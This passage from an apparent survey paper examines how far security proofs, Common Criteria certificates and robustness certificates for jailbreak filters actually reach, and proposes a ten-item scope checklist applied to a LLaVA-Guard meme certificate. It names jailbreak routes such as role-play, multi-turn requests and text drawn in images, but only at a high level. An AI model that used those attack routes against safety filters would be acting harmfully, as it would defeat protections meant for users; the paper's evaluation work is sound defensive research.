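They quote Shoup as an example of promising too much. Two decades earlier, he had written that a proof rules out all shortcuts, even those nobody has imagined, and leaves only a "full-frontal attack on the underlying hard problem". The attacks on Bluetooth, SSH and TLS were all shortcuts that did not solve the hard problem.

When the *Journal of Cryptology* published their first critique, an *Editor's Note* (2007) classed it as a "position paper" and acknowledged that some researchers thought it unsuitable for the journal. Goldreich (2006), in *On Post-Modern Cryptography*, had already called its claims "utterly wrong". But he also dislikes the phrase "provable security". He thinks "provable" adds nothing to a claim of security and suggests that researchers could call a scheme secure without being able to establish that it is.

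Goldreich defends proofs because an attacker acts after the designer has finished and usually does something the designer did not expect, so designers can't rely on intuition about normal conditions. He concludes that they can justify assumptions only about the attacker's computational abilities. Side channels are hard to reconcile with this conclusion, because a definition also has to specify what the attacker can observe, and the TLS proof and real software differed in what they let the attacker observe.

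A security proof can be correct even when the definition it relies on is inadequate. For example, a definition of secure encryption might require only that attackers cannot find the secret key. A scheme that ignores the key and sends every message unencrypted would satisfy it. Researchers have proved schemes secure under definitions with similar faults, and when others broke those schemes, some people blamed the proofs. Goldreich's *Letter to the Editor of the Notices of the AMS* accuses Koblitz of confusing a wrong proof with an inadequate claim. The distinction matters for scope because checking a proof line by line can reveal errors in the proof but never an inadequate claim.

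However, one of Goldreich's examples supports his opponents. He would abolish the practice of treating hash functions as ideal random functions, because many people mistake what he considers a sanity check for evidence of real security. Specialists all know that real hash functions are not ideal, and every theorem of this kind includes the assumption that they are. If people still misread these results, stating a condition is evidently not enough to prevent misreading.

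Katz (2007), in *The Koblitz Controversy*, granted that the earlier critiques contained some valid points but rejected their conclusions and tone. He also held that a successful attack on a proven scheme does not invalidate the proof, since no single definition can suit every environment in which people use the scheme. Barak, in another *Letter to the Editor of the Notices of the AMS*, wrote that security proofs give no more false confidence than proofs in calculus. That may be true of the mathematics, but people are more likely to buy a product because of a security proof than because of a theorem in calculus.

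The most useful reply for practitioners is Damgård's *A "proof-reading" of some issues in cryptography*. He calls the term "provable security" somewhat misleading, because every such proof depends on an unproved assumption, an efficient reduction and a model of the attacker. He adds that the assumption may be so close to the conclusion that the theorem establishes almost nothing.

He prefers the term "security reduction" and argues that even an inefficient reduction is valuable, because it rules out attacks that avoid the hard problem. He cites Bleichenbacher's attack on an older RSA encryption standard that had no such reduction. The attack decrypted messages without solving the RSA problem, so a reduction to that problem would have excluded it. His argument holds for attacks within the model, but RSA-OAEP did have a reduction, and Manger's side-channel attack still worked on a version of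 it.

Critics and defenders therefore largely agree that the phrase misleads, but they disagree about whether the search for a proof should guide the design of a scheme. A new name would do little for users. The word "argument" would not have helped someone writing TLS software in 2011, but a maximum permitted timing difference could have helped a lot.

Authors may also leave things out of a scope statement because their field has learned to ignore them. Each research community has its own style of proof and pays little attention to matters that don't fit it, such as error handling. Researchers who verified processor designs left timing out of their models because it seemed unimportant, and they did not anticipate Spectre. An outsider might have asked about timing, which is a reason not to let the author of a proof write the scope statement alone.

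### How product certification handles scope

Governments have certified the security of computer products for about forty years. The main international standard is now Common Criteria. An accredited laboratory evaluates a product such as a firewall or an operating system, a national body reviews the work, and more than thirty countries recognise the certificate. US agencies require the certificate for many of the products they buy for national security systems.

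Common Criteria has precise terms for scope:

- The **Target of Evaluation** is the part of the product that the laboratory examines. Everything else belongs to the "operational environment".
- The **Security Target** is the vendor's list of claims. The laboratory checks these claims and no others.
- The **evaluated configuration** is the exact set-up that the laboratory tested. Customers have to reproduce it by following the vendor's guide.

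In the formula used earlier, the Target of Evaluation is S, the Security Target supplies P, and the environment and configuration are part of H. A certificate covers one version of the product in one configuration, and it doesn't guarantee that the product has no vulnerabilities.

Patel (2026), in *SoK: Failure Modes in Common Criteria Product Evaluation*, sorts the ways evaluations go wrong into nine classes, drawing on public records and experience as an evaluator at one US-accredited laboratory between 2019 and 2021. Patel therefore explains how failures happen but doesn't estimate how common they are.

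Some assumptions limit what an evaluation covers. For example, a vendor can state that a company directory will handle user authentication, and the laboratory then assumes that authentication works and doesn't test it. Each such exclusion may be reasonable, but Patel warns that enough of them "hollow the evaluation out". The product still gets a certificate, and a buyer who doesn't read the Security Target can't tell that anything is missing. The seL4 developers also rely on assumptions, but they publish them as a list.

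Customers can also leave the evaluated configuration without noticing. Some settings disappear when the device restarts, and the instructions for restoring them may be in a separate supplement that administrators never open. Security patches cause a harder problem, because customers must either give up the certified version or keep running software with a known flaw.

Testing can be uneven even inside the boundary. An evaluator who tests a device as a server controls the computer that connects to it and can easily try unusual messages. When the device acts as a client, it has to start the connection itself, and many products offer no convenient way to control this, but the certificate records a pass in both cases.

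Patel also recounts failures of certified products that better scope statements would probably not have prevented. ROCA, a flaw in how certain chips generated RSA keys, made it practical to factor those keys, although the chips were certified at high assurance levels. TPM-Fail was a timing attack on trusted platform modules, chips that store a computer's keys. Attackers defeated a certified PIN-entry device by pushing a paperclip through a hole in the casing to tap an internal connection. The people who relied on that device could not see its certification report.

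Like the attack on HAWK, ROCA fell within the claimed protection, since the evaluation covered highly capable attackers but missed the flaw. Most evaluations provide less assurance. In the US model, the laboratory searches public sources for known vulnerabilities, then tests the product as an attacker with limited time and standard equipment would. A buyer who reads "penetration testing" may instead imagine skilled attackers working for weeks.

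Machine learning doesn't fit this system well. A laboratory can check a list of permitted ciphers one by one, but it can't check a classifier's behaviour that way, and retraining produces a new version. Patel considers it an open question what a requirement for a classifier should assert. One exact answer is a robustness certificate's guarantee that a label will not change within a stated set, but somebody still has to explain that set to the buyer.

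### What Cullen and colleagues propose

Besides warning that talk of guarantees can give users false confidence, the 2025 position paper by Cullen and colleagues asks certification researchers to address six open questions. Its proposals include the following:

- Researchers should work out how certificates fit into an organisation's other defences, such as human review, and who should see them.
- They should compare methods by memory use, running time and how well the work divides among many processors.
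- They should test on data that resembles real use, and explain what a radius means for that data.
- They should develop certificates for more distance measures, combine several measures, and extend certificates to models other than classifiers.
- They should build open, carefully checked software, as the OpenDP project has done for differential privacy, a mathematical method of protecting personal data.

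The proposal about radii matters most for scope. The paper points out that a radius of 2 might contain every other image in a dataset or none of them, and a user can't tell which from the number alone.

Cullen and colleagues also suggest that smaller organisations might satisfy an auditor just by recording their certificates. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper, because recording a number without knowing what it covers is close to the security theatre they warn against.

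They answer the objection that partial protection is better than none, and also the objection that certificates are currently meant for technical users, so researchers needn't worry yet about what the public expects. To the second, they reply that technical users need to know the limits too, and that managers and customers will eventually hear about the certificate without the explanation. This reply is plausible, and Common Criteria gives it some support, but nobody seems to have tested how people understand robustness certificates.

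The paper also advises showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model, which makes them harder to explain to users. An operator could keep each input's radius private and still publish the kinds of change covered, the share of inputs certified and the rate of false alarms.

### Ten things to state

There seems to be no standard for describing a jailbreak certificate. The list below draws on the sources in this section and the failures described in earlier sections, but none of those sources proposes it in this form.

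| Item | What the author should state | Failure that motivates it |
|---|---|---|
| Object | Whether the certificate covers a filter or the model it guards, and what it treats as fixed | Lindell's Bluetooth proof hashed whole points, while real devices hashed only x-coordinates; vendors can turn product functions into assumptions |
| Property | Which label cannot change, and that this label may be wrong | A classifier certified a black swan as a hook |
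| Perturbation set | The largest covered change, in words, pixels or grey levels | A radius of 3.76 covers four black pixels but not five |
| Starting inputs | Which original inputs the changes start from | A role-play written from scratch may have no flagged original nearby |
| Confidence | The chance of a false certificate, for one input and for the whole set | Cheng and colleagues reported larger radii than their number of noisy copies could support |
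| Threshold | The share of copies that triggers the filter, and how often harmless inputs do so | A text filter's average radius fell to zero when Chen and colleagues raised τ to 0.1 |
| Share certified | How many of all tested inputs qualify at one stated budget | Averages for the joint certificate cover 100 memes selected from 400 |
| Attacks not covered | Known attacks outside the perturbation set, by name | Intel advertised protection against "many hardware-based attacks", which did not include an operator with an interposer |
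| Implementation | The software, weights, settings and version | Rounding errors let attackers change labels inside computed radii; a patched product is no longer the certified version |
| Refutation | An observation that would show the certificate to be false | The TLS proof required uniform errors but gave no limit on timing differences that anyone could test |

Several of these items need to refer to the same budget. If an author reports the largest text budget, the largest image radius and the highest share of inputs certified, the three figures may come from three different experiments. The share should be a fraction of all the inputs tested, including those for which the method produced no certificate.

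### The list applied to the joint certificate

The joint image-text certificate of Delattre and colleagues is a good test of the list because their paper gives enough detail to fill in most of it. All the entries below use a budget of three added tokens and an image radius of 0.5, with σ = 0.5 and β = 0.25. They assume colour values from 0 to 1 and a 224 × 224 pixel image.

| Item | Joint certificate |
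|---|---|
| Object | The filter LLaVA-Guard, with noise on the picture and on the end of the text, and a fixed written policy; not the model it guards |
| Property | The label "unsafe" will not change to "safe"; no guarantee for inputs that the filter labels safe |
| Perturbation set | Up to three tokens added at the end, and at the same time a change of one grey level to about one colour value in nine, or some other picture change of the same length |
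| Starting inputs | Memes that the filter flags, although it passes the picture and the text separately |
| Confidence | 99% for each meme, from 10,000 noisy copies |
| Threshold | Unsafe if the filter flags more than about one copy in 22,000; false-alarm rate not reported |
| Share certified | 38% of 100 selected memes, which is about 9.5% of all 400 |
| Attacks not covered | Readable text drawn in the picture, role-play, requests spread over several turns, speech, longer additions to the text |
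| Implementation | Public code and a published policy prompt; a user should add the exact releases of LLaVA-Guard and of the program that removes noise from the picture |
| Refutation | A change within the budget after which the filter flags none of about 100,000 noisy copies of a certified meme |

The perturbation set is much smaller than the average radius of 3.76 suggests. An attacker who darkens a single white pixel can go only 73 of the 255 grey levels towards black before leaving this budget. If the attacker instead changes values by one grey level each, the limit is about

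(0.5 × 255)² ≈ 16,256 of the picture's 150,528 colour values.

The 9.5% takes the 38% to refer to the selected memes and counts the other 300 as uncertified.

The confidence entry also needs care, because a 1% error rate for each meme means that about one certificate in 100 could be false by chance in the sampling. To be 99% confident in all 100 certificates at once, Delattre and colleagues would have to cut the error rate for each to about 0.01%.

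For the same reason, one successful attack would refute that meme's certificate but not the method. Several refuted certificates out of 100 would suggest a mistake in the theorem or the software. The test needs about 100,000 copies because the threshold is so low.

The most important gap is the false-alarm rate, and filling it would not take much computing time. The calculation for miss rates also works here. If the filter blocked none of 299 harmless captioned pictures, with 10,000 noisy copies of each, a tester could certify a false-alarm rate of at most 1%. At the running times that Delattre and colleagues report, the test would take 4 to 42 hours on one H100 GPU, depending on the variant of the method.

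The policy prompt shows why the implementation belongs on the list. It tells LLaVA-Guard to answer "Safe" whenever the intent is ambiguous. If an operator deleted that sentence to make the filter stricter, the weights would stay the same, but the filter would label some inputs differently, so the operator would have to recompute every certificate.

Delattre and colleagues partly account for numerical error. They find each radius by repeatedly halving an interval and report the lower end of the final interval, so stopping early can only make the radius smaller. This does not protect against a faulty random number generator or rounding in the noisy copies.

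### Whether readers heed scope statements

Delattre and colleagues warn that people might misinterpret certificates as "complete safety guarantees", and say that the guarantees apply only to the stated budgets, noise, classifier and confidence level. The warning is clear and correct, but it comes in the impact statement, after the conclusion. The introduction mentions medical imaging, robotics and autonomous systems as fields that need formal guarantees. Someone who reads only the introduction could expect the certificates to cover much more than three tokens and a faint change to a picture.

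Under Common Criteria, vendors' Security Targets and the certification reports are usually public, but Patel writes that buyers rarely open them. By the time a product reaches a customer, all that detail has been reduced to the word "certified". This is one evaluator's judgement, not a measurement, but it fits the case of Intel's TDX, where some customers relied on the chips for protection that Intel had explicitly excluded.

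Authors also have little incentive to draw attention to a weak result. Patel cites security economists who point out that under Common Criteria the vendor chooses and pays the laboratory. Researchers who publish a robustness certificate usually write, test and describe it themselves. The share certified and the rate of false alarms are the entries most likely to put off a reader. A conference could require authors to report both, as many already require them to discuss limitations.

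Where a scope statement appears probably matters as much as what it contains. For the joint certificate, one sentence in the abstract could state that the method protected about one in ten tested memes against three added tokens and a barely visible change to the picture. That sentence would omit the confidence level and the threshold, but someone who read only the abstract would have roughly the right idea.

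Researchers could easily test whether this works by giving one group of engineers an ordinary abstract and another group the same abstract with the ten items, then asking both which attacks the certificate covers. Cullen and colleagues point to similar studies on differential privacy, which examined how people's expectations affect their behaviour and whether clearer explanations increase their confidence. An experiment on certificates should measure whether readers' answers are correct rather than how confident they are, because a good scope statement should often make readers less confident.

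Software can check some of the items without relying on readers. Patel recommends giving every certified device a command that reports whether the device is still in its evaluated configuration, and some vendors already supply tools for this. A safety filter could do the same by comparing its weights, policy prompt, noise settings and threshold with those on the certificate each time it starts. If the operator had edited the policy prompt, the filter would report that its certificate no longer applied.

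No such check can show whether attackers will stay within three tokens. The operator has to judge that from the starting inputs and the list of attacks not covered.
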